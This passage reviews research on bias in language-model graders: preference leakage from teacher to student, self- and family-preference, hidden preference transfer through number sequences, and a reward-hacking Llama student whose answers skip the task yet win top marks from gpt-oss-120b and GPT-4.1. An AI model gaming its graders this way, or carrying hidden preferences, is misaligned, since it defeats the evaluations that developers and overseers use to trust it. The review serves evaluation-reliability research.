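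Further tests could decide between these explanations. Researchers could train a classifier to identify a student's teacher and run it on students of every size. If Li and colleagues' conjecture is right, format alone will identify a small student's teacher more easily than a large one's. Researchers could also give all the students' answers the same format before grading, which should reduce the leakage most for the smallest students. To test the objection about poor answers, they could compare small and large students only on questions that both answer correctly. Any remaining difference would not come from the quality of the answers.

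### Style or recognition

Li and colleagues did not give the graders the models' names, so a grader could collude with its student only if it could recognise the student's text. To test this, they showed a grader one answer and asked whether it came from a model trained on data the grader had written, or showed it two answers and asked which one did. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time in both tests.

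| Grader | One answer | Two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama | 41.8% | 29.8% |

Gemini, the most biased grader, did no better than chance. Given two answers, Llama picked the wrong one 70 percent of the time, too often for pure guessing. It may have assumed that the better-looking answer came from its own student, but in the Mistral comparisons the better answer usually came from the other student.

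BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers often use to classify text, did tell the students apart. Li and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of the three students' answers, and it reached 82.4 percent accuracy on the rest, where guessing would give 33 percent. Separate work cited in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also found that students' outputs often kept identifiable traces of their teachers. However, BERT learned from thousands of labelled answers, which the graders didn't have, and the features it used may not be the ones the graders favored.

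Li and colleagues also rewrote the answers to change their style or format, and the score fell. This fits the idea that graders reward familiar style, but rewriting can also remove clues to the author, and a model that rewrites an answer may improve or blur its content. In one experiment reviewed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), rewriting both answers into a single style also reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

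The results for GPT-4o and Llama are further evidence against collusion. A grader that deliberately raised its own student's marks should have done so against every rival. But when GPT-4o's student was compared with Llama's on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own student hardly any more support than Llama gave that same student. Shared taste explains this more easily. Recognition may still play a part even if a grader can't name the author when asked, since its verdicts may depend on cues it can't report.

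Deliberate favour is more plausible when a grader knows who wrote the text than in Li and colleagues' blind comparisons. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that graders favoured their own answers more when they identified them as their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested the effect of labels on material that carried no trace of a model's style. Graders gave their own work an average mark of 5.16 when it was labelled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labelled as another model's.

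Leakage also varied with the type of question, as classified by GPT-4o. The leakage score was lowest for mathematics, at 7.7 percent, followed by about 17 percent for business, daily life and science, 21 percent for writing and 31.4 percent for programming. Li and colleagues count programming as subjective because a task can have several good solutions. A grader that reads code without running it also has to judge partly by appearance. Li and colleagues write in one sentence that leakage is more significant for objective questions, but this contradicts their own figures and the sentences before it, and is probably a slip.

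The researchers also sorted the reasons that graders gave for their verdicts. The scores varied little, from 27.9 percent for completeness to 32.4 percent for fairness, with factual accuracy at 29.2 percent and creativity at 30.7 percent. A grader may choose an answer for its style and then cite its accuracy, so the stated reasons are a poor guide to the source of the bias.

### Could the preferences pass through hidden signals?

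Removing visible style may not remove all the leakage, because research on subliminal learning suggests that text can carry a preference in other ways. In the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model with a hidden preference generated text unrelated to it, and a student model trained on that text acquired the preference anyway. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with freely available models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. After filtering the sequences, they trained a copy of the same model on 10,000 of them and asked it for its favourite animal.

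For several animals, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than a control student did. The effect was stronger with politicians. When a teacher was instructed to love Donald Trump, a Qwen student trained on its numbers named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. When they do, a training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's also moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction, whatever the text is about. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the mechanism in more detail. The teacher's instruction adds roughly the same shift to the model's internal activity on every prompt, and training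 on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost nothing. They argue that the effect rarely transfers between models because each model represents concepts differently.

On this account, subliminal learning can't explain Li and colleagues' main results, because leakage occurred even though GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama share no base model with Mistral-7B or Qwen-2.5-14B. In the second step of the inheritance tests, one Mistral model taught another, so teacher and student did share a base model. These students scored slightly lower than those taught directly by GPT-4o or Gemini, so sharing a base model didn't visibly raise scores.

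More recently, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that preferences can pass between different models through hidden signals in numbers, but much more weakly than between copies of the same model. They counted the training runs in which a student's probability of naming the animal rose above that of every control student. Between copies of the same Pythia model, a small model built for research, this happened in 97 percent of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, it happened in 14 percent of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Many of the strongest transfers between different models came after training so long that it damaged the student's command of language.

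Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way to distill a large model into a small one. With this method, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Selected verdicts can also transfer hidden preferences. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected the pairs of answers whose verdicts best matched a hidden instruction, and students with other base models acquired the intended trait from them. Neither method explains the scores of Li and colleagues' students, which were trained only on the teachers' text or unselected verdicts. But a developer who uses these methods could pass on preferences that no inspection of the text would reveal.

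A favourite animal is also very different from a taste in answers, and these experiments did not test whether a grader's taste can be passed on this way. A direct test would use the finished version of Mistral-7B as both teacher and grader, and train two students on its answers, one from the raw Mistral-7B and one from an unrelated base model of similar ability. Both would learn the visible style, but only the first would share the teacher's starting parameters. If the Mistral grader still favoured the first student more after both students' answers were rewritten in the same style, hidden signals would become a serious explanation for part of the leakage.

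## Whether graders favour their own family when quality is held fixed

The graders in Li and colleagues' main experiment had written their students' training text. A grader may also favour models made by its own developer. This is hard to test because some developers make better models than others. If a Qwen grader prefers Qwen's answers in 62 percent of comparisons, the grader may be biased, or Qwen's answers may be better.

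Awuni and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts from public chatbot benchmarks. Graders from all four families then compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 grader families). No model graded its own answers, so the experiment measures family preference rather than self-preference.

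### One set of answers, four graders

Each comparison is worth one point, which goes to the answer the grader picks. If the grader picks a different answer when the order is reversed, the two answers share the point. A family's support from a grader is the percentage of available points it receives.

| Family | Support from its own grader | Average support from the other three graders | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
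| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

The obvious test is to compare a grader's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Each grader's support must average 50 across the four families, so the four figures add up to 200. Qwen's grader gave Qwen 62.0, which leaves 138.0 for the others, an average of 46.0. It therefore looks heavily biased, by 62.0 − 46.0 = 16.0 points. Yi's grader looks fair, since the same calculation gives 49.7 − 50.1 = −0.4 points.

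But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst. To see how this affects the result, Awuni and colleagues split each figure into parts:

support = 50 + family's quality + this grader's extra support for the family

Quality and extra support are both departures from an average, so each adds up to zero across the four families. If one family is 6 points above average in quality, the other three are 2 points below it on average, and the gap is 8 points, or 4/3 of 6. The obvious test therefore measures:

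own family's support − same grader's average support for the others = 4/3 × (quality + extra support)

The alternative is to take one family and compare graders. They all see the same answers, so quality cancels:

own grader's support − other graders' average support for the same family = 4/3 × extra support

The corrected test gives a bias of 62.0 − 54.4 = 7.6 points for Qwen and 49.7 − 42.1 = 7.6 points for Yi. Differences in answer quality had raised Qwen's apparent bias by 8.4 points and lowered Yi's by 8.0. Across the four families, the bias measured by the obvious test had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers, compared with −0.24 for the bias measured by the corrected test.

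The average lift was 6.7 points. Awuni and colleagues found in May 2026 that the typical gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points. A lift of this size could therefore easily reorder close rivals, but it could not make a clearly worse model a clear winner. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* used the same corrected comparison and found small lifts for Gemma and Llama and a negative one for Qwen.

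### Unsteady graders

Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 78.8 percent of pairs with Gemma's grader, 53.4 percent with Yi's, 47.3 percent with Llama's and 42.1 percent with Qwen's. If a grader judges only by content and picks one of the answers with probability *p* each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50 percent. Gemma's and Yi's rates are higher than that, so indecision alone can't explain them, and the order must have influenced both graders to some extent. A grader that ignored content would match Gemma's rate by picking the first answer 88 percent of the time.

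Counting these reversals as ties hides any family preference on those pairs. Among pairs where the verdict did not reverse, the average lift was 21.1 points. This is not a better estimate, because Qwen's grader reversed its verdicts less often than Gemma's and so contributed more of those pairs.

An unsteady grader can also produce a lift without being biased. A grader that can't tell good answers from bad will give every family about 50 percent. The other graders gave Yi 42.1 percent, so such a grader from Yi would show a lift of 7.9 points. The actual lift was 7.6, so Yi's grader may have failed to detect that Yi's answers were weaker. A grader that is better than the others at telling good answers from bad can also produce a lift if its own family is strong, which may account for some of Qwen's. Gemma's lift is harder to explain in either way, because its grader gave Gemma's answers more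 than half the points while the other graders rated them below average. When Awuni and colleagues left out Qwen's grader, the average lift fell from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

### Human verdicts and predictable text

Awuni and colleagues also had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They dropped one researcher before the analysis because of low agreement with the others and suspiciously uniform ratings. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, a score of 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model graders matched this shared verdict 57.1 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common verdict would have matched it 42.1 percent of the time.

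Adding the human verdicts to the statistical model barely changed the estimated family preference, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 on the log-odds scale. The study's design made this result likely in advance, so it isn't strong evidence that quality does not explain the preference. All four graders judged every pair, which meant each answer had exactly one grader from its own family, whether it was the better answer or the worse one, and controlling for quality had almost nothing left to correct. The human verdicts also can't rule out that a family's grader rightly noticed merits that the other graders missed.

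Awuni and colleagues' estimate of how much graders favour their own family fell by 61 percent once they allowed for how predictable each answer was to its grader, but predictability may not cause the preference. Well-written text may be more predictable to graders, in which case favouring it is partly justified. Similar training within a family could also make a grader both better at predicting the family's answers and more likely to favour them, without one causing the other. To test whether predictability is the cause, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the quality of the answers the same.

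Predictability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A smaller family preference remained in Awuni and colleagues' model, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found self-preference on coding tasks even among the answers most predictable to the graders.

### Other ways of controlling for quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to control for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers, and three trained raters scored each answer on the same criteria. In simplified form, their model is:

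grader's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

Graders differ in leniency and sensitivity, so a grader that is generous to everyone does not appear biased. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower.

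The study's weak point is its human scores. Most answers got high marks, and chance-corrected agreement between raters averaged only 0.28. If the raters missed a difference in quality that the grader detected, the analysis treats it as bias. This would mostly affect the strongest models, which in this study included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which found no family preference, guarded against this by also subtracting the average deviation of unrelated graders.

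Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested only pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. The 20 models then graded these pairs. More capable models were as biased towards their own answers as weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. However, a strong grader may see real differences in quality between answers with such close scores. Having graders compare the answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

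More recent graders show self-preference too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Ansari and colleagues applied the same principle as the corrected test above:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the answer's own author

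All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was about half as large. These figures measure disagreement between graders, not error, since a model might be right about a treatment that the other seven misjudged. Medical questions often have better and worse answers, but the study had no doctors mark the models' answers.

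### Questions with known answers

When a task has known correct answers, it is possible to check whether a grader is wrong to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and short programs checked by running them. Eleven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven fixed rivals, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Each model judged every pair in both orders.

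To separate justified from harmful self-preference, Chen and colleagues kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct:

justified share = times the grader chose its own correct answer ÷ times it chose its own answer

harmful rate = times the grader chose its own wrong answer ÷ times its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right

The justified share and the harmful rate can both be high. Suppose a grader answers 90 of 100 such questions correctly, and chooses its own answer on 88 of the 90 it got right and 8 of the 10 it got wrong. Its justified share is 88 ÷ 96, or 92 percent, and its harmful rate is 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent.

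Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, but they also graded more accurately, with correlations between task ability and grading accuracy of 0.71 to 0.90. In mathematics, 96.6 percent of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were justified. On the few problems where it was wrong and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time. On MMLU, it made this harmful choice 73 percent of the time. The rate of such choices rose with model ability in mathematics and on MMLU, and less clearly in programming.

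When the grader is usually right, harmful cases are rare, so the justified share matters more to a developer comparing models, but the harmful rate matters more to someone relying on a model to catch its own mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models had a lower harmful rate when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates.

### Wrong answers written by other models

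A high harmful rate doesn't prove that the grader favours itself. A model that gets a question wrong will often judge the wrong answer correct, whoever wrote it. Questions that a strong model gets wrong are also likely to be hard to grade.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct rival answer stayed the same. They then calculated:

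excess = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

Only the excess counts as self-preference, because the grader has no answer of its own to favour in the second comparison. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', with 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the replacement answers accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original method would report. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

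The average hides a large difference between weak and strong graders. The table shows some of the results on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Grader | Chance of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 | −12.6 |
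| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 23.3 |

About a third of the self-preference remained in the strongest Qwen and Llama graders, and the excess rose steadily with size in the Qwen family. The figures for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are based on only 50 and 58 questions, respectively. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points, but Llama-3.3-70B had none.

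The excess could reflect the grader's belief in its own mistake, since the replacement might give a different wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with replacements that gave the same wrong answer and got similar, though less precise, results. This suggests that the excess depends on the wording or the reasoning, not just the conclusion. If some replacements came from the grader's own family, the method would also subtract any family preference, so it can't be used to dismiss Awuni and colleagues' lifts.

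Having graders reason before giving a verdict was a less reliable remedy by this measure. It reduced the excess for some graders but increased it for Qwen models.

### Does the grader recognise its own text?

Researchers often attribute self-preference to self-recognition, an idea that goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model and asked which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people.

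Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90 percent. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line. The researchers take this as evidence that recognition causes preference, but acknowledge that it isn't proof. Training also made the models more confident in comparisons generally, which could have pushed both the recognition and preference scores away from 50 percent.

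They also did not check whether the preferred summaries were better. Roytburg and colleagues did, using GPT-5 to decide which summary in each pair was worse. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose the worse summary when it was its own than when it was another model's. This is the opposite of the expected result, but it is based on fewer than 200 summaries and on the judgments of GPT-4's successor.

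Hiding which model wrote an answer is a more direct test. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) used multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, where each model chose an option and gave a reason. When a grader's own answer was wrong, its preference for that answer had a correlation of 0.63 with its identifying the answer as its own. After an unrelated model replaced two words in the grader's answer with synonyms, the grader was less likely to recognise the answer and less likely to prefer it wrongly. The swaps had less effect when unrelated models graded the same pairs, and 30 human annotators saw no difference in quality.

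The changes were small, and recognition does not fit all of them:

| Grader | Recognised its own answer, before and after | Chose the rival's correct answer over its own wrong one, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

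Mistral-Small rarely identified its own answers, yet it wrongly preferred them about as often as Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS did, and it improved the most after the swaps. Either it responded to cues it couldn't report, or the familiar wording influenced it without recognition.

Mahbub and Feng expected an even larger improvement when the grader rewrote its rival's answer in the grader's own style. Instead, both recognition and harmful self-preference increased. With no difference in style left, the graders apparently relied on content and labelled the answer they agreed with as their own. This also weakens the evidence from the correlation of 0.63. A grader that agrees with a wrong answer will tend to label it both correct and its own, so the two verdicts can be correlated even if the grader cannot recognise its own answers.

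Style still had some influence of its own. Mahbub and Feng swapped the reasoning between the two answers, so that the grader's reasoning supported the rival's correct option and the rival's reasoning supported the grader's wrong one. The three stronger graders then moved towards the correct option.

### False labels and collusion

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested whether models favour their own work when none of them writes any prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model had recognisable habits, and a simple classifier identified the right model for 50.7 percent of the selections, compared with 10 percent by guessing. The models then graded all the selections without labels. Most gave their own selections higher marks, but this advantage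 disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, and excluded two graders whose marks fell mostly on two neighbouring points of the scale.

The researchers take this as evidence that familiarity isn't the cause, since a model's own choices should be familiar to it. But every selection used the same sentences, so no model had an advantage in predictable wording, which is the kind of familiarity Awuni and colleagues measured. The result fits the idea that the preference comes mostly from the prose.

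Graders gave a selection an average of 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, and it made no difference whether the label was true. The effect was largest, at 0.57 points, for how well the elements depended on each other. Six of the ten graders both raised marks for work labelled as theirs and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. In a second test, with research proposals, the same labels raised marks for novelty but slightly lowered them for feasibility.

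Other experiments with labels had conflicting results. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the false labels on one set of news articles but not on the other, and Llama 2 showed no clear change on either. Showing who wrote each medical answer in Ansari and colleagues' study slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places.

A grader's explanation may not reveal that a label affected its judgment. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), graders preferred answers labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, and answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950, but their written reasons never mentioned the labels.

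A grader can respond to a label as automatically as it responds to the order of the answers, so label effects don't amount to collusion, which has to be deliberate. In blind grading, most of the apparent self-preference also occurs with other models' mistakes, and even a grader that almost never identifies its own text can prefer it. These results don't rule out deliberate favouritism by a model that hides what it recognises, but they can be explained without it.

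Removing model names is a sensible precaution against label effects, and rewording answers may reduce the effect of style. Neither helps when the grader would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading. Grading then requires the correct solution, or a program or person that can check the answer.

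## An 8-billion-parameter model trained against a copy of its grader

Most students in the earlier sections learned by copying a teacher's text, but a student can also learn from a grader's scores alone. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a small grader that imitated a large one. The student scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 on a creative writing benchmark, even though its answers did not do what the prompts asked.

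### The chain from labels to final marks

This kind of experiment goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a "gold" grader with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. The gold grader labelled pairs of answers, smaller graders learned to predict the labels, and a student trained against one of the smaller graders. The gold grader could then mark the student at any point in training. The smaller grader's score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed this curve:

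gain in gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d measures how far the student's answers have moved from their starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks when ln d = α ÷ β − 1 and returns to zero when ln d = α ÷ β, so a student that moves about 2.7 times as far as the peak has lost everything it gained. Larger graders had a smaller β, which made the peak higher and put it at a larger d.

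Researchers still use the design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) pairs a gold grader of 70 billion parameters with small graders of 0.6 to 4 billion.

Liu and colleagues gave the gold role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It marked about 164,000 answers by various models with a whole number from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters then learned to reproduce the marks. Some gave a mark straight away. Others first learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its marks, then practised marking by reinforcement learning with this reward:

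reward = 1 − (predicted mark − gpt-oss-120b's mark)² ÷ 81

A grader that misses by three points gets 1 − 9 ÷ 81, or 0.89. This second stage mostly taught the graders to produce a well-formed verdict, which they had failed to do 5 to 10 percent of the time.

Next, the student wrote eight answers to each of many new prompts, and the small grader's marks were the reward. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, gpt-oss-120b marked the student's answers to 1,000 prompts not used in training. The student never trained on text written by gpt-oss-120b, which could influence it only through the small grader's marks.

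### A falling score and a rising one

With graders that did not reason, Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern as Gao and colleagues. Most students eventually got the top mark of 9 from the grader they trained against, while their marks from gpt-oss-120b dropped. Larger graders raised the peak and delayed the drop, but even the 14-billion-parameter grader did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths they tried.

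The models trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter graders that had learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did much better. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. This counted as success in the experiment because gpt-oss-120b's scores served as the ground truth.

Liu and colleagues then read 100 of the Llama student's outputs. The outputs did not carry out the task, but they persuaded the grader that they were good answers. The grading prompt already contained a rule to treat answers crafted for a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this student's method, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

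Liu and colleagues' two graders made the same mistake, and the usual warning sign of reward hacking, a growing gap between their scores, did not appear. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends checking for this gap by scoring a student throughout training with both the training grader and a stronger one from another family. A fixed bias in either grader shifts all its scores by a constant, so it cannot make one grader's scores rise while the other's fall. The method works when the stronger grader detects flaws in the student's answers that the training grader misses.

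The 1.7-billion-parameter grader trained on the reasoning did not produce this result. Models trained against it still got lower scores from gpt-oss-120b as training went on, though their scores fell less than those of models trained against its non-reasoning counterpart.

### The results under GPT-4.1

Liu and colleagues also tested the Llama student on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark in Li and colleagues' experiment. The grader, GPT-4.1, compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 250 creative writing prompts and with those of OpenAI's o3-mini on 500 hard prompts, mostly in software and mathematics. The table gives win rates after the benchmark's adjustment for style.

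| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B student, pairwise grader | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B student, single-answer grader | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The second row comes from a separate run in which an 8-billion-parameter grader compared the student's answers with each other. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers it beat. Comparing answers took about six times as long as marking them one at a time, so Liu and colleagues tried it only on a small scale. This run produced the stronger result, a win rate close to that of o3, one of OpenAI's best models in 2025. Without the style adjustment, this student won 99.2 percent of the creative writing comparisons and 97.2 percent of the hard-prompt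 comparisons.

The single-answer student's lead over Gemini 2.5 in creative writing is fairly small, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap slightly. Its lead over Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a model from its own family almost nine times its size, is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also gave both students a higher win rate in creative writing than it gave itself.

On hard prompts, the single-answer student fell back to 39.1 percent. GPT-4.1 has to write its own answer to these prompts before comparing the other two, which may have made its judgment harder to influence. But the pairwise grader's student did well despite the same instruction.

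Two other students, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, did not reach the same level. Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting model makes the difference, but they did not test why. The high benchmark scores therefore come from two runs with the same starting model. These runs show that a small student can find such a method, but not how often small students will do so.

GPT-4.1 is also not entirely independent of gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI made both. Arena-Hard-V2 offers Gemini 2.5 as another grader, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are more clearly labelled and its results easier to reproduce. A run with Gemini 2.5 would have shown whether the method also works on another developer's grader.

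### Why this is neither shared style nor collusion

A shared taste explains why a grader prefers one attempt at a task to another, but not why it gives a top mark to an answer that leaves the task undone. Both students also still scored about 90 percent in creative writing after the style adjustment, so length and formatting cannot account for their scores.

Collusion does not fit the evidence. The Llama student is from a different model family than either grader, and the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to penalise exactly this kind of answer. Liu and colleagues print one of its judgments in full. In it, gpt-oss-120b reasons that the answer is correct and finds nothing adversarial, so as far as that reasoning shows, the grader made a mistake.

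Once a few of the student's answers happened to persuade the grader, training would have made similar ones more common without the student needing to intend anything. This fits the slow start and the sudden rise.

Reward hacking is therefore a separate explanation for a small model's high score, and changing the grader is less effective at detecting it than at detecting preference leakage. The Llama student's score stayed high with a different grader, with new prompts, and when answers were compared instead of marked individually, but anyone who read a handful of its answers would have noticed the problem.

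### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Before training any students, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small grader agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers. On their scale, 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Small grader | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's marks for its students |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, copied the reasoning | 85.94 | Ended high |
| 4B, reasoned without copying | 85.10 | Ended low |
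| 8B, copied long reasoning | 89.34 | Ended high |
| 8B, copied medium-length reasoning | 85.99 | Lower than with long reasoning |
| 8B, reasoned without copying | 85.99 | Ended low |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Ended low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.72 | Ended low |

The two 4-billion-parameter graders are the closest comparison. Both reasoned before marking and went through reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b's marks, but only one had first been trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Their agreement scores differed by less than a point. Students trained with either grader got high marks from it, but only the students of the one trained to copy the reasoning also got high marks from gpt-oss-120b. The 14-billion-parameter grader with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but its students also did well only under their own grader and not under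 gpt-oss-120b.

A likely reason is that the agreement test used ordinary answers, written by a range of other models. Training moves a student away from ordinary answers and towards whatever its grader overrates. Suppose a grader overrates a kind of answer that makes up one in 10,000 ordinary answers. A test with 738 answers has about a 7 percent chance of including one, and misgrading it would barely change the agreement score. After enough training, nearly all of the student's answers could be of that kind.

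The students' success carried over to gpt-oss-120b only when their grader had copied that model's reasoning. The copy may have inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so that the same outputs fooled both. Or copying the reasoning may have removed the weaknesses peculiar to small graders, leaving only those that strong models share. The results under GPT-4.1 fit the second explanation a little better, though the two models may share weaknesses because both come from OpenAI. Researchers could test this by training a small grader on the reasoning of an unrelated strong model and checking whether its students also succeed under gpt-oss-120b.

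Either way, gpt-oss-120b's marks are a poor measure of a grader's usefulness here, because the small graders that scored best on them were those that taught a student to avoid the task most convincingly.

### Accuracy and usefulness in other experiments

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a similar split between two graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three standard tests. A student trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one of the tests, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 percent of its correct verdicts, such as praising a bulleted list when the real merit was sympathy for the user, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Across the graders they tried, the students' results correlated weakly with accuracy (0.22 to 0.38) but strongly with the share of verdicts that were correct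 for sound reasons (0.92 to 0.96).

The contrast is probably less sharp than these figures suggest. Lai and colleagues compared only a handful of graders with nearly the same accuracy, which limits how well accuracy could predict anything. Liu and colleagues' experiment also gives reason to question Lai and colleagues' measure of the students. The best student's average rose from 53.9 to 61.7, but its scores fell slightly on all five tests with checkable answers. The whole gain came from three benchmarks that use model graders, including Arena-Hard-V2, where its score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. The gain may be real, since training on human preferences should improve conversation more than mathematics, but these scores alone can't show that.

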